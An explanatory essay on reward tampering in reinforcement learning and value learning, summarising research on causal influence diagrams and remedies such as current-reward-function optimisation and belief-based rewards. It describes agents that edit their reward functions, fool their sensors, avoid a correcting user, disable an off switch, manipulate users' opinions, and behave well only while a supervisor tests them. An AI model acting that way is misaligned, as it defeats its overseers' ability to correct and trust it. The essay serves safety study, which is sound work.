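# Reward Tampering and Manipulated Value Learning: One Failure or Two?

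## The question and the causal diagrams used to answer it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The designers choose how to compute the reward so that a high total should go with a task done well. But the computer that holds the reward program, the sensors that feed it and the people whose judgements shape it are all part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent can sometimes raise its reward by influencing them instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering.

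In a related approach, value learning, the agent starts without a fixed goal and uses evidence, such as a person's choices and instructions, to infer which reward function it should pursue. That evidence is also part of the world, so the agent may be able to influence it.

Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the bug as an example of how a capable agent playing for points could skip the game and write a maximal score directly. Such an agent is still hypothetical. In a second hypothetical case, an assistant program learns from conversation what its user wants and earns reward for satisfying the user. The user wants a thorough search of a large archive, but the assistant persuades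 the user that a one-page summary would do just as well, then writes the summary. The user is content, and the assistant has earned its reward without altering the score counter.

A milder version of the assistant's behaviour may already exist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has hypothesised that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". Everitt and colleagues consider this reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content.

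The agent that edits its score and the agent that edits its user's wishes both collect a high reward without doing the work that somebody originally wanted. The question is whether this is one failure or two, and whether a remedy for the first agent would also work on the second. It might not, because a designer can try to put a score counter out of an agent's reach, but an assistant that has to talk to its user can't do its job if the user is out of reach. Still, both cases have the same causal outline, in which the agent acts on something that raises its reward, so a shared remedy may be possible. Testing this requires formal tools.

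### Intended and observed reward

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent picks an action $A_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. The agent receives a reward $R_t$ that depends on the state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + \dots + R_m]$ over an episode of $m$ steps. In a small example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent walks around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area.

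In an MDP, the agent can freely select its actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. These assumptions are less restrictive than they look, because time steps can be as short as necessary and the "state" can be as large as the physical state of the universe. Everitt and colleagues instead question the assumption that a designer can attach a reward to every state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task.

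They therefore separate two quantities that an ordinary MDP treats as one. The intended reward is what the designers would give if they scored the task correctly, and the observed reward is what the agent actually receives. The implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, converts information about the state into the observed reward. The reward is written $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R)$, where the parameter $\Theta^R$ determines which reward function is in use. The implemented function at time $t$ has parameter $\Theta^R_t$, and the intended one has $\Theta^R_*$. In value learning, the agent does not know $\Theta^R_*$ and has to estimate it.

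Observed reward can differ from intended reward without any interference from the agent. Suppose the programmer of the grid world had given one point each time a diamond enters the goal area. An agent could then keep earning points until the episode ends by pushing the same diamond in and out. This is reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function but leaves the program and its inputs as the programmer set them up. Reward tampering is improper influence on the reward function or on the information it receives. An agent would be tampering if it rewrote the program to return the maximum reward whatever happened on the grid. A better reward function can fix gaming, but even a perfect one gives no protection against an agent that can replace it.

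The word "improper" matters here because an assistant that answers a question honestly also influences what its user asks for next, and nobody would call that tampering. Improper influence is hardest to distinguish from legitimate influence in value learning, where the agent is supposed to interact with the people it learns from. Theorists there call a learning process riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's own policy.

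### Causal influence diagrams

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system will do if its training makes it good at its objective. A causal influence diagram is a graph of arrows without cycles, with three types of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for what the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. Round chance nodes (also called structure nodes) stand for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses.

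*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the notation with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity has arrows to step count and to fitness, the recommendation has an arrow to fitness, and an information link runs from step count to the recommendation. A Markov decision process (MDP) can be drawn in the same notation. Each state and action has an arrow to the next state, each state has an arrow to its reward, and an information link runs from each state to the action taken in it.

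Everitt and colleagues distinguish the graph from the model. The graph records only which variables may depend on which others. The model adds the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of that variable's parents in the graph. Many different models fit one graph, and this explains most of the limits of diagrams discussed below.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent would use its decision to control a variable $X$ only if controlling $X$ would make a difference to its utility and the decision can affect $X$. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would gladly control the weather, because it affects his grass, but the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, though he can use it to control the grass.

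The formal definition combines both requirements in a nested counterfactual. Let $D$ be the decision and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if the agent followed its policy as usual while $X$ alone took the value it would have had under $d$. The alternative decision reaches the utility through $X$ and by no other route. According to Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ when every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

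$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes before deciding. An earlier preprint, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, is more explicit about the quantifiers: for every optimal policy there must be some set of observations that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative decision $d$, for which the two sides differ.

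We can picture this less technically by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that works through $X$ makes any difference to utility, even if that difference isn't a gain. An agent whose best action happens to disturb $X$ in a way that lowers its utility also meets this definition, because it would use the extra copy to undo the disturbance.

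Computing such counterfactuals requires a full model. The attraction of the theory is a theorem that needs only the graph: a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node,

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$, so substituting one for the other changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then changing $X$ doesn't affect the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. To prove the converse, we can construct a model with an incentive for any graph that has a path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and the utility at the end equals the copied value. The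 best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting $X$ to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

Both opening cases contain a path that meets the criterion. One runs from the game-playing agent's moves through the stored score to the observed reward, and the other runs from the assistant's conversation through the user's wishes to the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues also draw this parallel. They interpret Russell's suggestion that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer as an instrumental control incentive on either the function or the overseer.

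### A worked example: posts, opinions and clicks

The standard example in this literature is a content recommender that chooses posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not posts that influence the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable. In the diagram, the decision (posts) has arrows to the utility (clicks) and to the user's influenced opinions, which also have an arrow to clicks. The user's original opinions affect both the influenced opinions and a model of the user that the recommender consults before choosing posts.

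Some invented numbers show the definition at work. The user starts out calm. Political posts agitate the user, while apolitical posts do not. The expected number of clicks depends on both the posts and the mood:

| | User calm | User agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 3 | 8 |
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 6 |

Political posts lead to an agitated user and 8 clicks, while apolitical posts lead to a calm user and 5 clicks, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. The nested counterfactual for opinions uses apolitical posts as the alternative $d$. The recommender still shows political posts, but the user's mood is what it would have been after apolitical ones, so the user is calm and clicks 3 times. Since 3 differs from 8, there is an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. The same test on the user's original opinions gives 8 clicks with either type of post as the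 alternative, because no choice of posts can change what the user thought beforehand.

The agent also has an incentive to control clicks, which the designers want. An incentive to control a variable is not harmful in itself, and it does not determine how the agent will control that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and watches anything that either matches the preference or is addictive. The recommender gets utility 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Matching the preference and showing addictive content both earn 1 every time, so both policies are optimal.

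To remove the unwanted incentive from the posts example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the recommender earn utility for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for actual clicks. This amounts to crossing out the agitated user's column in the table. Political posts now earn 3 and apolitical posts 5, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. The redesigned diagram has no path from posts through influenced opinions to utility, so one can see without any calculation that the incentive is gone. However, if engineers train the model on clicks from users whom earlier posts have already agitated, the effect of agitation returns through the data.

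The table also shows how an incentive differs from an intention. Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Here apolitical posts with a guaranteed agitated user would earn 6, less than the 8 from political posts. Agitation alone is not a sufficient reason for showing political posts, so by this definition the recommender has an incentive to agitate the user but does not intend to. Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds a converse definition, by which an agent intends to influence a variable if, without that influence, its chosen policy would do no better than the alternative. Political posts with a calm user earn 3, less than the 5 from apolitical posts, so by this definition the agitation is intended. All of these concepts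 share the same path criterion, so a diagram cannot distinguish them.

### Why a diagram can only rule an incentive out

Suppose the user's mood has no effect on clicking, so political posts get 3 clicks and apolitical posts get 5 whether the user is calm or agitated. The graph, including the path, is the same as before, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. But the counterfactual mood now makes no difference, so the incentive has disappeared. The same diagram therefore fits both a recommender with a strong incentive to agitate its users and one with none. This is why Everitt and colleagues say in their reward tampering paper that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. The theorem's "if and only if" is consistent with this. It guarantees that every graph with a path has at least one model with the incentive, so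 no sharper test could work from the arrows alone.

How often a path comes with a real incentive is an open question. Carey points to a related result that when the arrows of a graph allow two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost all models of that graph. Something similar might hold for incentives, but the thesis doesn't prove it. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so the path is the same whether the incentive is worth a thousandth of a click or a thousand clicks.

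A negative verdict is much firmer, though it has conditions of its own. The arrows have to be right, which is often manageable because many of them follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The theorem also covers only a single decision, whereas an MDP has one at every step. One can treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then one can't tell which step an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, one can keep one decision and turn the rest into chance nodes. Carey proves that if the path is then missing, that decision carries no incentive on the variable, whatever policy the agent follows at the other steps.

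Even a correct finding that an agent has no incentive to influence something rules out only influence that serves the agent's utility. The agent may still influence it as a side effect. For example, a recommender with no incentive to shift a user's opinions may still shift them if the posts the user would have clicked on anyway happen to be persuasive.

In the most awkward case in Carey's thesis, the criterion's answer depends on which part of a program is called the agent. Q-learning is a common training method in which a program estimates the reward to expect from each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole program as an agent maximising reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, and the criterion allows an incentive to control that state. If the diagram treats only the inner part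 that picks the action as the agent, the utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. There is then no path through the next state, so the criterion rules the incentive out. But the program takes the same actions under either description, and any harm it does to the next state could be just as finely tuned to its objective. Carey considers more principled ways of deciding which variables count as decisions, and finds that they too depend on how the modeller describes the system.

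## Tampering with the reward function and with what it observes

An agent can tamper with its reward by changing the implemented reward function or by changing the information that reaches it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues model the two kinds of tampering separately and propose different remedies for each.

### A reward function that the agent can change

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function. To represent reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the parameter of the implemented function change from one time step to the next, with probabilities

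$$P(\Theta^R_{t+1} \mid \Theta^R_t, \Theta^R_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The new parameter can depend on the old parameter, the intended function $\Theta^R_*$ (through a user who corrects mistakes), the state and the agent's action.

This model covers every way an action might alter the reward function, including harmless ones, so it needs a criterion for improper influence. Designers rely, often implicitly, on certain conditions under which they expect the implemented function to match the intended one, now or eventually. Typically, they assume that the agent does not modify the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. Everitt and colleagues call these the intended-RF conditions (RF for reward function) and represent them as a set of state-action pairs. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

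By this definition, an agent can tamper without changing the program. If the designers count on a user to correct a faulty reward function, an agent that avoids the user is tampering just as much as one that edits the code. Whether an agent has tampered also depends on what the designers assumed and which part of the world they regard as the reward function, so it can't be determined from the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP alone.

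Everitt and colleagues give the example of a real experiment from the 1950s, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that activated it and forgot to eat. They also describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

### Rocks, diamonds and a mistaken reward function

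A version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the definition at work. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, now determine the reward:

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they intend the reward function to give +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the initial function has these values swapped. The grid contains a parameter tile for each value, and when the agent stands on one of these tiles, that value switches sign. The grid also contains a user, and if the agent steps onto the user's tile, both values are set to the intended ones. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the two parameter tiles.

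The table gives the reward per time step under each setting:

| In the goal area | Initial function | After the user's correction (intended) | Both numbers at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From the initial setting, the agent needs to switch only the diamond number to reach the last column. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0. An agent that accepts the correction and delivers only the diamond observes the intended reward of 1. A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans optimally therefore sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

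The causal diagram of this model contains a path from the agent's action through the next reward function to the next reward. The path does not prove that the agent has an incentive to tamper, so Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may" have one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum in every state would have no reason to change it. The grid is a specific model in which tampering increases the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues have published code for the grid, but their results for it, here and below, are derived from its rules and describe the behavior of an optimal agent rather than a trained one.

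### Judging the future by the current reward function

The standard agent tampers because it expects tomorrow's reward function to evaluate tomorrow's state. At time $k$ it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

The remedy replaces $\Theta^R_t$ with $\Theta^R_k$, so that the agent evaluates every future state with the reward function in force now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k).$$

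Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the grid, it removes the agent's incentive to switch the diamond number. Making the switch and delivering one diamond and one rock would produce an observed reward of 2 per step, but the initial function gives that outcome 0, less than the 1 it gives for a rock alone. Altering the current function might also benefit the agent, but it can't do so, because $\Theta^R_k$ already has its value when the agent chooses its action.

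Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. It can even rewrite its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues also list Daniel Dewey among those who discussed the method. Dewey's 2011 work concerns agents that hold several candidate utility functions and learn from evidence how much weight to give each.

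*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what goes wrong without such a safeguard. A generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility function to 1 whatever happens. The result is perfect by the new function, even though the command does nothing to win the game, which was the goal under the old one. The agent then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function.

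An agent that judges a change to its utility function by its present one therefore has a reason to leave its goals alone. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this by contradiction. Suppose that changing the policy, including the utility function, were a strict improvement according to the present utility function. The new policy would then have to do better than the original at some later point. But the original policy already picks whatever is best by the present utility function at every point, so no new policy can do better. Hibbard assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor write its program.

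Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved that, for a suitable agent, essentially all optimal policies are of this kind. Their result matters more for safety because it leaves no bad optimal policy for the agent to settle on. Their model lets the agent make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities. The designers also do not have to penalize self-modification, which is convenient because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's program run faster.

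### Two responses to a goal that may change

Under current-reward-function optimisation, if the reward function changes halfway through an episode, the agent's later actions serve a different goal from its earlier ones. It may spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the next ten pulling them out. This problem is called time-inconsistency (TI), and an agent may or may not plan for it.

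A TI-considering agent plans for it. It treats its own future choices as if other agents were making them, each with the reward function of its own time. To compute such a plan, the program starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $k$ it finds the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta^R_k) \;\middle|\; s_k, \theta^R_k, a_k, \pi^*_{k+1:m}\right],$$

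where $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ stands for the choices it has already worked out for the later steps, under whatever reward functions will then be in force. Changing the next reward function changes those later choices, which change the later states, which matter to the agent now. The diagram therefore contains a path from the agent's action through the next reward function to its current objective. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions discussed below, preserving the reward function is the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for it.

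In the grid, the TI-considering agent leaves the parameter tiles alone, but it also avoids the user, because a correction would make its future self avoid rocks. It then collects rocks for the rest of the episode, which the designers don't want. Avoiding the user breaks one of the intended-RF conditions, so the agent still tampers by the definition above, even though it never rewrites the parameters.

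A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if its present reward function would also govern all its later actions. It picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta^R_t) \;\middle|\; s_t, \pi\right]$$

and acts on the first step of that policy. At the next step it repeats the calculation with whatever reward function it then has. The program needs no prediction of future reward functions and no backward calculation, which makes it simpler. Its plan rests on a false assumption whenever the function is about to change, and this is where the safety comes from. Since the plan treats later actions as independent of later reward functions, no path leads from the agent's action through those functions to its objective. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence them in either direction. In the grid, it neither avoids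 the user nor visits the parameter tiles. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position, with a wall to the agent's right, so the agent sets out for the rocks, gets corrected on the way and goes on to collect diamonds.

The outcome depends on the layout, however. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out, so if its best route bypassed the user, it would go on collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect its reward function, so if a parameter tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it and switch the number by accident.

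Everitt and colleagues accept this trade-off, preferring a TI-considering agent when protecting the reward function from accidents matters more and a TI-ignoring agent when the user's ability to change it matters more. The trade-off also explains an apparent conflict with the 2016 result that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent both uses its current utility function and anticipates the effects of modifying itself. That standard of harmlessness assumes that the current utility function is worth keeping. In the grid, that function is wrong, and the agent that anticipates a change of goal preserves the mistake.

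Everitt and colleagues describe a second set of remedies, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, in which the agent plans for corrections without resisting them.

### The three assumptions

These conclusions depend on assumptions that the reward function is isolated from the rest of the world in particular ways. Each assumption corresponds to an arrow that the diagrams leave out.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can inspect it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate, and the rewrite would lead to higher reward even as measured by the old function.

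The reward function must also give no information about how the world will change. If a user's reaction to an altered reward function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may alter the function just to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this problem, because it plans as though its future selves will not observe their reward functions, so it needs only the other two assumptions.

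Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that the reward at a given time depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed at that time. A designer could break this assumption by adding a bonus for every step on which the stored diamond number equals +1. The agent's current reward would then depend on what future functions contain, so the agent would have a direct reason to change them.

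Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings to violate these assumptions to some degree. For instance, other people can often read a program's source code. The assumptions are still a useful list of places to look, because a designer who starts from the code could easily overlook all three.

### Which learning algorithms plan for interference

The agents so far are ideal planners. Practitioners train agents with learning algorithms, and it is not obvious which algorithms would produce a TI-considering agent and which a TI-ignoring one. The closest evidence comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies a related disturbance, in which something overrides the agent's actions. For example, a supervisor may stop a robot, or damage to a motor may change what a command does. In the paper's model, the agent proposes actions using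 its policy $\pi$, and a separate rule $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that action $a$ actually takes place in state $s$.

Three of the four algorithms they compared keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$ for the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus a discounted estimate of what will follow. They differ in how they compute that last part:

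- Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the next state, whether or not the agent will be able to take that action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the estimate for an action that the policy proposes in the next state.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that actually takes place there, after any override.

The fourth, an evolution strategy, keeps no such table. It tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward in total.

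Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the estimates that would be correct if nobody ever overrode the agent, so both ignore overrides. The proof assumes that training visits every combination of state and action infinitely often and, for Virtual Sarsa, that the policy comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the current action, and in some environments it has no stable solution to converge on. A method that maximises total reward directly accounts for all overrides.

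They then trained all four algorithms in an environment with a supervisor. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, however, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. Every algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column below follows from the rules of the environment:

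| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task properly everywhere would earn 1.8. Only the evolution strategy earns more. Its policy behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the reward once the supervisor has let it through. Langlois and Everitt regard the lowest-scoring agents as arguably the best to have, since they expose the flaw.

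Two further environments show the drawback of ignoring interference. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly learned to leave the switch alone (although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated late in training), while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two did not. An algorithm that doesn't take overrides into account lets itself be stopped, but it also fails to protect itself from damage. The choice between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents involves the same tradeoff.

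Everitt and colleagues infer that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. Not all variants are, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still ignores interference. This refutes an earlier hypothesis that algorithms consider interference if they learn about the policy they are currently following, as Sarsa does, and ignore it if they learn about the best available policy, as Q-learning does. The experiments overrode agents' actions but never changed a reward function, so extending the results to altered reward functions relies on an analogy. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases something changes what the agent will do later, and the issue is whether the agent takes that into account when it chooses what to do now.

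### Fooling an intact reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. The car stops driving and collects the reward for arriving. It has tampered with the input to the program that computes the reward, but the program itself is exactly as the designers left it.

To model this, they give the agent and the reward function only a partial view of the world. Both receive an observation

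$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where the parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how features of the world that matter to the task show up in the observation. The agent's actions can change this parameter. Some changes are normal, for instance when a robot turns its head and the camera image changes with it. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside the range of variation that the designers intended.

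The restriction to features that matter to the task is necessary. Suppose a robot puts a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the image is related to the complete state of the world in the same way as before, but it no longer depends on whether the room is clean. This makes input tampering harder to identify than reward-function tampering. A designer can give the reward function any input and check what it returns, but can't present a camera with arbitrary states of the world.

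Input tampering also closely resembles reward gaming, since both leave the reward function intact. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a special kind of gaming in which the agent exploits the function by giving it false input. But gaming can also happen when the observations are accurate, as when an agent earns points by repeatedly pushing the same diamond in and out of the goal area.

In the grid for this second problem, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Visiting one tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four positions in the agent's view, and the fake stays in that position as the agent moves. Another tile adds fake rocks. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The optimal policy for a standard agent is to fill its view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area,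 which earns the maximum reward without moving the grid's one real diamond.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described a general version of this grid earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent picks an ordinary action and a program $d$, which the box uses to turn the true observation $o^e$ into the observation the agent receives. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box.

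For a reinforcement learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, the argument is short. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $p$. Doing without it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that an agent in a world without a box could earn the full reward of 1. The first quantity exceeds the second when

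$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. Exploration can bring this probability, $p$, as close to 1 as necessary, so doing well at the real task delays the switch to the box but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One pursues a fixed goal defined by its observations, and would have the box show the goal as achieved. The other earns utility by predicting its next observation, and would have the box produce something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from it. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs.

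They also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The box can always give it the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat is losing the program that operates the box.

Using the delusion box can deprive an agent of information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see their real environment, while the reinforcement learning agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect with sensors. If the agent and its reward function share one sensor, showing it a fake image deprives the agent of information it may need, which gives it some reason not to tamper. Tampering is more attractive when the sensors are separate, because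 the agent can then deceive the reward function without losing that information.

Current-reward-function optimisation does not stop an agent from tampering with its observations. A function that counts the diamonds in an image gives the same count for a fake image as for a real one, so it makes no difference whether the agent evaluates its plans with today's function or tomorrow's. Ring and Orseau note that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its goals only when the change is good by the standard of the old goals, would not keep an agent from using the delusion box.

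### Rewarding histories

Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies for input tampering. The first lets the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest observation alone. The reward can then depend on whether the agent has followed a particular policy. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid with fake diamonds, such a function would reward the agent only for taking one step up and one step to the right and then stopping, so the agent would no longer get any reward for visiting the tiles with the fakes.

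This proves that a suitable function exists, but it is little help in designing one, because a designer who already knows the right policy can program it directly. A useful reward function would reward a completed task however the agent completed it, and such a function is difficult to design when the agent can influence the evidence of completion.

History-based rewards don't prevent tampering with the reward function either. A reward function that takes the whole history as input could give no reward to an agent that tampered with it, but once the agent has replaced that function, it no longer determines the rewards. A designer therefore has to combine the two remedies to cover both kinds of tampering, for example by giving a current-reward-function agent a history-based reward function.

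### Rewarding beliefs

The second remedy comes from Hibbard, who started from introspection. He cares about the happiness of his dogs, which are out of sight and, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He evaluates his mental model of the dogs rather than what he currently sees, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate. Hibbard proposed that an artificial agent should likewise infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the model's state.

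One of Hibbard's two examples quantifies the effect. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false, keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous guess matches the variable. It normally observes the variable directly, but it can also overwrite its observation. If utility came from the observation, the agent would write in whatever it had guessed and score 1 every time. If utility is computed from the model, overwriting the observation doesn't change the variable and stops the agent from keeping track of it. An agent that keeps observing the variable predicts it correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its observations.

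*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state. ("Wireheading" is a common name for reward tampering.) But if utility is simply the reward signal, no state is better for the agent than one in which it has fixed the signal at its maximum of 1.

Hibbard's argument has limits, some of which he points out himself. It consists of two worked examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. It also relies on the environment being unpredictable. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so the utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate. The designers also have to define utility in terms of a model that does not exist yet. If they specify that John Smith should be healthy, for example,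 the agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith and to health in its learned model, and the method fails if it finds nothing or the wrong thing.

Everitt and colleagues generalise the proposal. Their agent has a predictive model that summarises the history so far in a belief state $B_t$, and the reward is $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$. Observations affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs. An agent that has just taped a fake diamond to its lens can still know that the diamond is not real.

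This moves the difficulty to the reward function, which now has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose one predictive model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another encodes the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. Either further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

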